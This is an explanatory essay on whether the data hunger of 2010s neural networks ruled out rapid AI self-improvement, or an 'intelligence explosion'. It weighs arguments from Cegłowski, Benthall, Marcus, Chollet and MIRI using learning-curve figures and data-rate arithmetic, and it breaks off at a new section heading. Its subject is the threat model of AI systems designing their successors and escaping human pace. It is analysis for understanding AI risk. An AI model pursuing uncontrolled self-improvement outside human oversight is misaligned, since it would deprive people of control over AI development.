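# Did sample-inefficient learning ever rule out rapid AI self-improvement?

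## How machines learned in the 2010s, and what rapid self-improvement means

The data argument is that an artificial intelligence (AI) cannot improve itself rapidly because it needs very large amounts of data to learn. Several critics of the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind, made versions of this argument in the 2010s. They were right that the neural networks of that decade, which had just overtaken older methods at recognising speech and images, learned from thousands or millions of examples where a person seemed to need a handful. Whether this ever implied slow self-improvement is a separate question from whether machines still learn that way, and the two are easily confused. The answers to both depend on what a machine's learning consisted of and how fast "rapid" is.

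### Learning from labelled photographs

The standard method was supervised learning, in which a program receives many inputs, each with its correct answer, and adjusts itself until its own answers match. The best-known case is the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Contestants had to write a program that names the object in a photograph, choosing among 1,000 classes such as "red fox", "water bottle" and "restaurant", and, from 2012, 120 breeds of dog. The organisers supplied 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A photograph paired with its class name, or label, is called a labelled example.

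People supplied the labels. The organisers collected candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture showed what it was supposed to. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five, for example, while a picture of a cat needed far fewer. When the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand, they found five errors.

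The program that learned from these pictures was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the network takes in the pixels of a photograph and produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes. Back-propagation then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have brought the scores closer to the label, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. After that the weights stay fixed, and the contest's organisers score the network on 100,000 photographs whose labels they withheld.

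The network that made the method famous had 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports that the network's first guess was wrong on 37.5% of the test pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest, and that all five of its best guesses were wrong on 17.0%. Both figures were considerably better than any earlier result. In *Deep Learning*, written at the end of 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus dates the field's revival to the work of 2012.

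### What halving the error costs

Sample efficiency means how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The usual way to measure it is a learning curve: researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger portions of a collection, and plot the error against the number of examples. At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly fifty years' worth of processor time. In all four areas, once there was enough data for learning to get going, the error fell as a power of the number of examples:

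error = a · n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of examples, a is a constant that depends on the problem and the method, and the exponent b sets how steep the curve is. To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/b. Take an imaginary classifier that gets 40% of pictures wrong after 1,000 examples:

| Exponent b | Examples needed for 20% error | Examples needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
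| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.3 | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

Theory had mostly led researchers to expect the exponents in the first two rows. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For first guesses on ImageNet, the exponent was 0.309, close to the third row. For language models that predict the next word, it was about 0.066, but this describes a different measure (roughly, how unlikely the model rated the actual next word). That measure can never reach zero because nobody's next word is fully predictable, so it may be impossible to halve it with any amount of text. By the same formula, even a 10% reduction takes about five times as much text.

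The formula also fails at both ends of the curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the ImageNet networks did little better than random guessing. At the other end, Hestness and colleagues expect error to reach a floor that more data cannot lower, partly because some labels are wrong, though their real tasks had not yet reached it.

Better methods moved the curve down, but the Baidu team found nothing that changed its steepness. On such a flat curve, matching even a small drop in error takes much more data. In one comparison, a different rule for adjusting the weights lowered a language model's error by about 5%. With an exponent near 0.095, getting the same gain from data alone would have taken about 1.7 times as much text. Theory did not explain the measured exponents. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) still called the theoretical understanding largely lacking, and built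 a toy model that can produce any positive exponent.

Russakovsky and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, at labelling ImageNet pictures. One person practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 new ones with five guesses each, and missed 5.1%. GoogLeNet missed 6.8% of the same pictures. A second person practised on only 100 and missed 12.0% of a smaller set. The first person practised on far fewer examples than the network's more than a million, but also saw 13 sample pictures beside every class name and had spent decades looking at dogs, bottles and restaurants. A network that starts from random weights has no such earlier experience. Anyone making a claim about sample efficiency has to decide how much of that experience to count.

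### Four meanings of "needs a lot of data"

Labelled examples are only one of the things a machine can lack. Labelling them takes human attention, and the supply grows about as fast as somebody pays for the work.

A program can learn from text and images without labels by hiding part of the material from itself and learning to predict the missing part. In text, the next word serves as the answer, so nobody has to annotate the data. People still have to write the text, however, and the supply is finite. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of useful public text written by people, and warns that it is running out.

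Programs can also learn from trials in a simulator, where they act inside a piece of software and observe what happens. The company DeepMind trained networks this way to play Atari video games, with screen pixels as input and joystick positions as output. Marcus counts this work, along with DeepMind's board-game programs, among the cases where deep learning used thousands, millions or even billions of examples. That count is a fair measure of sample efficiency, but computers generated the examples, and more computers can generate more per day.

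Trials in the physical world do not speed up like that, because they are limited by calendar time. A robot arm takes a second or two to close its grip however fast its processor is, and some results take much longer. *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, gives the example that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

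We can therefore infer very little about the other columns from a large number in one of them. Knowing that ImageNet needed a million labels does not help us predict how long a million simulated games will take, or whether a system that learns from raw text needs labels at all.

Developers also combine the four. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly unlabelled text or other data. In the computer vision of the 2010s, developers often pretrained on ImageNet's labelled pictures instead. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes practitioners who first trained a network on the ImageNet contest data, even though their own problem had quite different classes, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A fine-tuned network keeps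 much of what it learned about edges, textures and shapes, so the new task typically needs far fewer labels than training from random weights would.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of by copying correct answers. It tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. In the Atari work, the game's own points could serve as the reward. A person may have to design the reward but doesn't have to know the right move. Developers increasingly look for improvements in post-training, which means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026 as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

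### The intelligence explosion

The idea that the critics attacked is older than these networks. The British mathematician Irving John Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

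Good gives no figure for the speed in this passage, and a few lines later he writes that a machine could "gradually" improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from experience much as a child does, with an instructor and through positive and negative reinforcement. His original account therefore included learning and, by implication, the time it takes.

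Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Anthropic, for example, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. Under the broader definition, people may still choose the research directions while machines do a growing share of the other work. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which better software alone drives the acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case in which computing hardware stays constant once AI can do all the research.

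Machines could become very clever without improving themselves rapidly. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubts that runaway growth will come with it. A system might improve itself forever and still not get far. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2.

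In the data argument, "rapid" self-improvement means that years of progress, at the pace human researchers kept before AI took over the work, happen in months, and that each step comes faster than the last. This definition avoids Walsh's objection that "exponential" growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale chosen for intelligence.

The second half of the definition, the acceleration, makes a large difference to how quickly capability grows. If capability doubles every twelve months, growth is impressive but steady, and ten doublings take ten years. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten fit into just under two years, most of them in the last few weeks.

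### Impossible, slow or delayed

A writer who says that the need for data "rules out" an intelligence explosion may mean any of three different things.

Suppose each new generation of a system takes a year to build, with eleven months spent gathering fresh data and one month on everything else. If AI learns to do that last month's work ten times faster, a generation still takes a little over eleven months. Speeding up that work further can't bring the total below eleven months unless data gathering also gets faster, so self-improvement happens but stays slow.

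The result changes if later generations can reuse the data the first one gathered. The first generation still takes more than eleven months, but after that a new one can follow every three days. In this case, the need for data delays rapid self-improvement by about a year but has no other effect on it.

Neither story makes self-improvement impossible. It would be impossible only if no amount of money or time could obtain the necessary data, or if the gains shrank as they do in Walsh's example. Both are much stronger claims than that networks learn from a great many examples, and the evidence from ImageNet and the learning curves establishes neither.

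The distinction between impossible and slow still matters. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects impossibility in its title but concedes some slowness in its subtitle. Forethought expects the early stages of a software intelligence explosion to be slower and progress to accelerate afterwards, so its forecast is much closer to "delayed" than to "slow".

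## The case that data needs would prevent it

Most of the critics were answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the data argument most bluntly in a talk against the book, also titled *Superintelligence*, which he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He posted the text on his website, Idle Words.

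### Nothing to tweak

Cegłowski first restates Bostrom's case as six premises, one of which is that an artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics. He points out that anyone who accepts this premise has to believe the machine could redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at human speed from human tutors. He then offers eleven objections. The one he calls "The Argument From Actual AI" takes up four short paragraphs.

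He argued that AI was succeeding because people were training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not because anyone had built complex algorithms that improved themselves. Breakthroughs therefore depended more on having the right data collections than on radically new algorithms, and he expected Google's new home voice assistant to bring in still more data. He added that a trained network is opaque and that there is "no place to recursively tweak" it, except by retraining it on even more data.

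The remark about tweaking bears on self-improvement. A programmer who wants to speed up a hand-written program can find the slow routine, read it and rewrite it. The ImageNet network of 2012 had no such routines, only 60 million weights. Marcus similarly complains that developers can identify the parts of a network only by their position in it, not by a readable name such as "last_character_typed". An AI that inspected its own network in 2016 would have found a very long list of numbers, with no indication of which to change to become better at, say, designing networks. The usual way to find better values was back-propagation, which needs examples.

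Combined with the learning curves of the time, Cegłowski's argument suggests that improvement would keep slowing down. On the ImageNet curve, a system that collected 1,000 examples a day would halve its first-day error by about day ten and halve it again by day 100, but the third halving would come only after nearly three years. Cegłowski gives no such figures, but this is what "retraining on even more data" would mean for a system that could neither collect data faster nor find a better method.

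He also argues, in what he calls "The Argument From Childhood", that an AI could not collect data much faster. Learning from the real world means watching things that take seconds or longer. The first AI would also have only people to interact with, so it would have to develop at their pace. He notes that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, and suggests that people might have to look after a young AI for decades. He admits that an AI could perhaps grow up faster than a child, but says it isn't clear how much faster. The animal comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that machines mature for the same reasons animals do. The point about events that take seconds is much harder to answer.

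Walsh had made a similar point in February 2016. He argued that speeding up a dog's brain is unlikely to produce a chess player. In people, intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and he wrote that it is "not at all clear" that a faster clock could replace them. *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, calls the dog argument speculation until somebody can run the experiment on an accurately simulated digital dog.

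Cegłowski's account was a mostly accurate description of AI in 2016. In May of that year, Marcus (2016) said in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* that the algorithms in use had been around since the 1980s and that the real changes were big data and huge machines. But he also credited a series of small technical tricks, so data did not explain all of the progress. The Baidu learning curves, published a year after Cegłowski's talk, fit Cegłowski's account well.

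### Bostrom's equation with rising resistance

Cegłowski's talk contains no mathematics. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, supplies some. Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the model of growth in Bostrom's book:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence and t is time, so dI/dt is how fast intelligence grows. O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. None of these quantities has a unit, so the equation cannot predict a date, but it can show what shape growth would take under different assumptions.

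A system that works on itself adds to the effort, so O rises with I. Benthall writes this as O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is everyone else's, such as that of a team of researchers. If recalcitrance stays at some constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

More intelligence makes intelligence grow faster, so I rises exponentially. Benthall takes this to be the intelligence explosion in Bostrom's argument. Growth would be even faster if R fell.

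Benthall then lets R rise with intelligence too, as R = γI + δ:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

When I is large, β and δ hardly matter, and the I in the numerator cancels the I in the denominator. The speed of growth approaches the constant α/γ, so intelligence grows linearly.

The difference soon becomes large. Suppose intelligence I starts at 1 and effort O = I + 1, with time in years. If resistance R stays at 2, intelligence reaches about 14 after four years and about 296 after ten. If R = I + 1 instead, resistance also starts at 2 but always equals effort, so intelligence grows by exactly 1 a year, reaching 5 after four years and 11 after ten.

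Benthall suggests that resistance would rise because some improvements are much harder to find than others. A system would make the easy ones first and then have to search longer and longer for the rest.

Benthall's standard for an explosion is low, since he counts steady exponential growth as one. This helps his case, because a system that cannot grow exponentially cannot have doublings that come faster and faster. But his model gives linear growth only if R rises in proportion to I. If R rises with the square root of I, growth still speeds up, though not exponentially. Benthall writes that the model is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. A stronger argument would need a reason to think that R rises steeply for some ability that every intelligent system must have.

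### Why a perfect reasoner still needs data

Benthall chooses the ability to predict. Hacking partly involves predicting what a computer network will do, and manipulation partly involves predicting what people will do. He proposes that becoming more intelligent in any domain partly means getting better at predicting what happens there. If prediction strongly resists improvement, a system cannot bring about an intelligence explosion on its own.

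He models a predictor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability the predictor gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is the probability of the data over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time, and it lands heads once. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is biased is now 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.625, or 60%. A computer a million times faster would finish the calculation sooner but get the same answer, because 60% is correct given the evidence of one toss. Raising the probability to about 98% would require tossing the coin nine more times and getting heads each time.

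Benthall lists four things that a predictor could improve, and for each one he asks what limits it and how strongly it resists.

| Factor | Limit | Resistance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect Bayesian update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the system cannot alter it intelligently |
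| Data | None | Unknown |

In the coin example, a system could decide to start with a prior of 90% that the coin is biased, but without evidence this would be a guess. Benthall defines the prior as whatever the agent believes independently of data, so any good reason to change it would have to come from data. The argument depends heavily on this definition. If a system tries out ten network designs on pictures it already has and keeps the best one, Benthall has to count the gain as coming from data, even though nobody collected a new picture.

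The answer depends on the entry for data, which Benthall leaves open. A system cannot collect data purely by itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is learning about, and how hard that is depends on the environment. More data may not help, since a biased sample can make predictions worse. He concludes that if new data and new hardware become harder and harder to find, resistance rises with intelligence, and the chance of an explosion can become negligible.

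Hestness and colleagues' learning curves suggest one way to fill in the missing entry, though Benthall does not use them. If each halving of the error counts as one step of intelligence, each step takes roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Resistance then rises far more steeply than in Benthall's equation, where it rises in proportion to intelligence. Even if the supply of data grew exponentially, the error would halve only a fixed number of times per year.

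Benthall is more confident in his summary than in his argument. At the top of the paper he "considers and rejects" the possibility of a machine that modifies itself into a superintelligence and destroys humanity. At the end he repeats that his arguments are not decisive, and the self-improvement he describes is slow rather than impossible. His practical advice follows from the two remaining factors, data and hardware. If these limit the growth of intelligence, he writes, regulators of data storage and computing hardware may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. He also expects many systems to compete for those resources, without any single one taking control.

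### Nine hundred hours of Frostbite

Neither Cegłowski nor Benthall measured how much more data machines needed than people. Critics could find a number in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a comparison of human and machine learning by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues. One of their test cases was *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, avoids bears and geese, and must enter the finished igloo before time runs out.

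DeepMind had trained its Atari program, the deep Q-network, on 200 million frames of each game. That comes to about 924 hours of play, or 38 days without a break. The professional gamer in the comparison had about two hours of practice per game. The figures for *Frostbite*, including those for a later and better version of the program, were as follows:

| Player | Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
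|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | About 2 | 100% |
| Original program | 924 | Under 10% |
| Improved program | 2 | Under 3.5% |
| Improved program | 116 | 19% |
| Improved program | 231 | 46% |
| Improved program | Full training | 83% |

Random play scores about 1.5%, so after two hours the improved program was barely better than chance. Another version eventually reached 96%. Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves, after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They practised for no more than 20 minutes and scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in their last sessions, compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

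*Frostbite* was an unusually bad game for the program, which equalled or beat human players at 29 of the 49 games it learned. The researchers' own attempt at the game was informal, and their comparison sets single sessions against an average over thirty. People also start the game knowing what ice, birds and houses are. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of several hundred times. The 924 hours are therefore strong evidence that machines needed many examples, but because they took place in a simulator, they don't show that people had to provide those examples.

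Cegłowski's worry about learning everything again is closer to what happened when the task changed. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. According to Lake and colleagues, changing the colours of the objects, or the goal, would ruin the program's performance unless someone retrained it. A person can switch at once to aiming for the lowest possible score, or to beating a friend by just a little. Researchers had begun to let networks share what they learned across games, but the benefits had so far been modest.

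Marcus reports the same weakness in *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and paddle. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor to DeepMind's program, and the trained program failed when they moved the paddle slightly higher or lower, or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

### Learning from a definition

The best-known complaint about data is in Marcus's *Deep Learning*, which appeared in January 2018 and lists ten problems with the method, starting with "data hungry". Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Anyone who reads that definition can immediately work out whether they or their best friend has one. Marcus argues that deep learning at the time had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a verbal definition. He also cites his earlier experiments, in which seven-month-old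 babies picked up abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

He could also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's inventors and a co-author of the 2012 ImageNet network, who warned in 2017 that networks of that kind might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". Their design lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture, but not from every angle. To cover every angle, developers would need either exponentially more feature detectors or exponentially more labelled pictures.

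An experiment from 1997 suggests why more data of the same kind might not help. Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. They learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, for instance by turning 15 into 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Adding units or layers made no difference. These networks were tiny by later standards, but Marcus thought the large ones of 2017 had the same basic trouble with anything outside the range of their examples.

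A critic could easily apply this to self-improvement, though Marcus does not. A machine trying to design a better AI than anyone has built must go beyond existing examples. If it can't generalise that far, it has to wait until examples of the better AI exist.

In his 2016 remarks Marcus also distinguished data that are easy to get from data that are hard to get. Almost anyone can transcribe speech, but pairing a sentence with a precise statement of its meaning takes a linguist, and there are infinitely many sentences. Atari data are easy to generate, and the player has only eighteen possible moves at any moment. A household robot has far more choices and far less room for error, since its owner doesn't want it to "put your cat in the dishwasher even once". This distinction supports the data argument better than the raw counts do. The speed of learning depends on whether the examples have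 to come from a slow source, and in 2016 it looked as though they did for language and robots.

### Critics with other conclusions

Few of these people said that data needs ruled out an intelligence explosion. Marcus concluded that deep learning is one tool among several and that general intelligence would need others too. He mentioned "apocalyptic" fears only to say that they still seemed like science fiction. He worried most that researchers would stay too long with methods that gave easy results. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* credits him with the argument that training a system to human level with current methods will take more data than anyone can obtain. Even that argument is about whether current methods could reach human level, not how fast a machine that got there could improve itself.

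Lake and colleagues wanted to know what people have that the Atari program lacked. They had already made progress on a related problem, learning a new handwritten character from one example, by representing each character as a sequence of pen strokes. By comparison, the standard collection for training networks to read digits has 6,000 pictures of each digit. The improved Atari programs also got their higher scores through changes in method, namely better replay of past experience and more efficient sharing of weights.

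The people with the best evidence that networks needed too many examples also believed that better methods would need fewer. They saw the need for data as a fault in one technique and were trying to fix it. This weakens the data argument, which holds only if the need would persist under any technique a self-improving system might discover.

François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, concluded in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that an explosion cannot happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and disputes nearly every step. Chollet argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of body, surroundings, upbringing and culture, and that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He compares improving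 only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt to increase output, since other parts of the system become bottlenecks. He thinks such bottlenecks are why science has advanced at a steady pace, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before, and he expects the same of self-improving machines.

Chollet, like Benthall, forecasts linear progress, but his argument doesn't depend on how many examples a machine needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was annoyed by the essay, likewise summarises it as a case about culture, hard limits on intelligence and the failure of humans to improve themselves recursively. Chollet could have made the same argument even if someone had invented a network in 2017 that learned every skill from one example. His argument lends some support to the idea that a machine depends on outside experience, but not to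 the idea that it needs a lot of it.

### The argument in four premises

Of these writers, only Cegłowski and Benthall argued from data needs to a conclusion about self-improvement, and neither set out every step. The version below is a reconstruction that draws on both of them and on the evidence from Marcus and from Lake and colleagues. None of these writers endorsed all of it.

1. Premise 1 (many examples): Learning a new skill takes a machine far more examples than it takes a person.
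2. Premise 2 (outside supply): Useful examples must come from people or the physical world, at a pace the system cannot speed up.
3. Premise 3 (fresh start): Each improved system must learn its skills again from such examples.
4. Premise 4 (no better method): AI improves through more data, and a system cannot find learning methods that remove the need for it.
5. Conclusion: Therefore, AI cannot improve itself rapidly.

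If the premises all hold, the result is the slow case described earlier, in which every generation spends eleven months gathering fresh data. Each generation would need many examples (Premise 1) and could not gather them any faster (Premise 2). Each would have to wait the full eleven months again (Premise 3), and none, however capable, could get by with fewer examples (Premise 4).

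## The case that the argument never ruled it out

The four premises fairly described most AI in 2016. But the conclusion is about what a later machine could do and how long it would take, and several writers argued at the time that no such conclusion follows. One gap is that none of the premises specifies a length of time. Together they imply that each generation must gather many examples at a pace it cannot change, but that pace could be fast or slow. The eleven months of data gathering in the earlier example were an assumption. If gathering takes eleven days instead, a system that fits the same four premises gets through about thirty generations a year.

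The premises do imply the weaker claim that steps cannot keep getting shorter forever, because a fixed wait sets a minimum length for each one. But if each eleven-day generation brought as much progress as human researchers used to make in six months, the system would fit about fifteen years of progress into one year, and few people would call that slow.

### Ten million examples, three ways

Sample efficiency determines how many examples a machine needs. How long it has to wait also depends on how fast the examples arrive:

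time = examples needed / examples gathered per hour

Suppose a machine needs 10 million examples to learn some skill.

| Source of examples | Examples per hour | Time for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, each labelling a picture every 10 seconds | 36,000 | About 35 eight-hour days |
| A simulator that runs 1,000 trials a second | 3.6 million | Under 3 hours |
| 1,000 test rigs, each running physical trials that take an hour | 1,000 | About 417 days |

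The machine is equally inefficient in every row, but the longest wait is 3,600 times the shortest. Only the rigs support the data argument's conclusion. The labellers finish in seven working weeks, and a company could hire 1,000 of them and finish within a week. More rigs would help too, but someone has to build them, and they don't help when each trial depends on the result of the one before.

*Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a collection of photographs in which paid workers traced the outlines of 2.5 million objects. A thousand outlines took more than 22 hours of work, or about 80 seconds each. At that rate, 100 people would need about 275 eight-hour days to trace 10 million, which is more than a working year. Whether human labelling is a slow source of data therefore depends on how difficult the labels are and how many people are paid to make them.

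Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, report that robot arms at Google made 800,000 attempts to pick up objects. Nobody had to label the attempts, because each arm photographed the scene, moved, closed its gripper and then checked whether the attempt had worked. Even so, with between 6 and 14 arms running at a time, the attempts took two months. At that rate, ten million would have taken just over two years.

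A simulator can sometimes replace the arms. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the company OpenAI trained a network to turn a block in the fingers of a robot hand. They judged physical trials too slow and costly, so they used 384 computers to simulate the hand, which produced about two years of experience every hour. At that rate, the 924 hours that DeepMind's program spent on *Frostbite* would take just over three minutes. The simulation was crude. For example, it treated soft contacts as rigid and turned the joints directly, although the real hand pulls them with tendons. To keep the network from relying on these errors, the team varied the friction, weights, delays and direction of gravity from one simulated trial to the next. The trained network then worked on the real hand.

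This moved a skill from the slowest row of the table to the fastest, but only because people already understood hands and blocks well enough to write the simulator. Nobody can write one for a process they don't yet understand. Gathering data is also only part of the work. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* points out that a computer can spend longer learning from a game than playing it.

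A fast source of examples also helps less and less if the learning method stays the same. On the ImageNet learning curve, each halving of the error takes roughly ten times as many examples. A machine that has used 10 million examples and gets more from the simulator in the table would collect enough for the next halving in about 28 hours. Collecting enough for the second would take 12 days, the third almost four months, and the fourth more than three years. This is the best reply to the claim that fast simulators settle the matter, so a great deal depends on whether the machine can change its method.

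### Three days or three decades

In December 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the point about time more generally in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Chollet had argued that a mind depends on a particular body, upbringing and environment. Yudkowsky agrees that any general learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem, and regards this as a mathematical truth. But he argues that this doesn't imply the learner needs a large amount, or so much that learning becomes slow. An AI learning to control an octopus's body might take three decades, but it might also take three days.

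Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but it would still kill anyone nearby. Similarly, a proof that self-improvement faces some limit or obstacle is of little use without an estimate of its size. Yudkowsky says at the start that he is testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so his reply removes a reason to expect slow self-improvement without showing that it would be fast.

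MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* makes a similar point about childhood. It compares AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, with Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016. MIRI guesses that the two had played about the same number of games before their match, though Lee was 33 and AlphaGo about two. In fact, AlphaGo had learned from about 160,000 recorded games between people and then from millions against itself, far more than anybody could play in a lifetime. The correct figures strengthen MIRI's point, because they show that the program overtook Lee in a fraction of the time despite learning much less efficiently.

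MIRI's other example is a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. That adds up to 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A program trained on a year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of one doctor's experience. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison holds only for questions that a year of records can answer. However many patients they cover, those records don't include how a treatment begun in January turns out ten years later. An old doctor has seen fewer cases but has followed some of them for decades.

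### The trained network and the method that trained it

Cegłowski complained that a trained network has no place to tweak. This is true of its weights, but people wrote the program that adjusts the weights, and they can read and change it line by line. MIRI gives the example of an AI that notices it could replace the multiplications in its network with a cheaper operation. It could install the change, restart and run faster. If it found a better learning algorithm, it would learn new subjects faster. Neither change requires anyone to know what the 60 million weights mean.

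The same distinction affects what we can conclude from networks that fail when their task changes. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, using the same design and training settings for all of them. The network for *Breakout* was useless for *Frostbite*, but the method that produced it worked, more or less, on dozens of games. More strikingly, OpenAI trained its robot hand with the same learning system, unmodified, that it had used for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game *Dota 2*, even though the weights for one task would have been meaningless in the other.

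Trained networks can still be very brittle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports how agents performed after small changes to the Atari games they had trained on. When the paddle and ball in *Breakout* turned red, one agent's average score fell from 391 to 4. That change barely affected another agent, but its score in *Boxing* fell from 96 to −65 when the two boxers swapped positions. In *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, two agents that normally scored 33 scored 0 when the cars stopped moving, even though this should make crossing easier.

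Results like these are good evidence that a network needs new examples when its task changes, but we can't infer much from them about improvements to the training method. If an AI found a way to train networks with half as many examples, the discovery would be a few pages of code, and the AI could apply that code to *Breakout*, *Boxing* and robot hands without first learning any of them.

A weakness of this objection is that the AI doing the research would itself be a trained network. If it had seen only existing methods, it might fail to invent new ones, just as Marcus's small networks failed on odd numbers. Trial and error could partly solve this, because a researcher doesn't have to be right the first time. The AI could propose a thousand changes, train a small network with each, and keep the ones that work. It would then need more computing power but wouldn't have to generalise as well.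 This wouldn't help if all thousand proposals were variations on the same bad idea.

### What the human brain proves

A person can learn to recognise a new handwritten letter from a single example, so learning a letter doesn't inherently require thousands. Cegłowski accepts this kind of reasoning. In his talk on Idle Words, the first premise in his summary of Bostrom is that thinking minds exist and must therefore be possible. He adds that human intelligence is an accident of evolution and that there is no reason to think it is near the maximum. He compares this to speed, where people built a motorcycle that is faster than a cheetah, though evolution never produced one. Yudkowsky uses almost the same comparison against Chollet. He argues that no animal has wheels or steel bones because evolution had no easy path to them, while engineers use both wheels and steel.

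It is less obvious what the brain proves. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that the gamer and the Atari program were not doing the same task, because the gamer had spent years on problems with a similar structure before playing *Frostbite*, while the program started with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, writing that people never start from scratch, "or even close", and that this is the secret of their success.

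Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours by the age of twenty, more than 120 times the program's 924 hours. Evolution had also shaped the brain before those hours began. If all this counts as training, the human lead in sample efficiency shrinks and may disappear.

The brain therefore shows that a learner can gather broad experience once and afterwards pick up a new game in minutes, not that a learner can start with nothing and need little. This still weakens the data argument almost as much. A machine that could do the same would need one long period of learning at the beginning, and would need another only if Premise 3 (fresh start) held. Even the first period might take less than twenty years, because the machine could read what people have already written, while a child has to live through each day.

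### A machine that works on the methods

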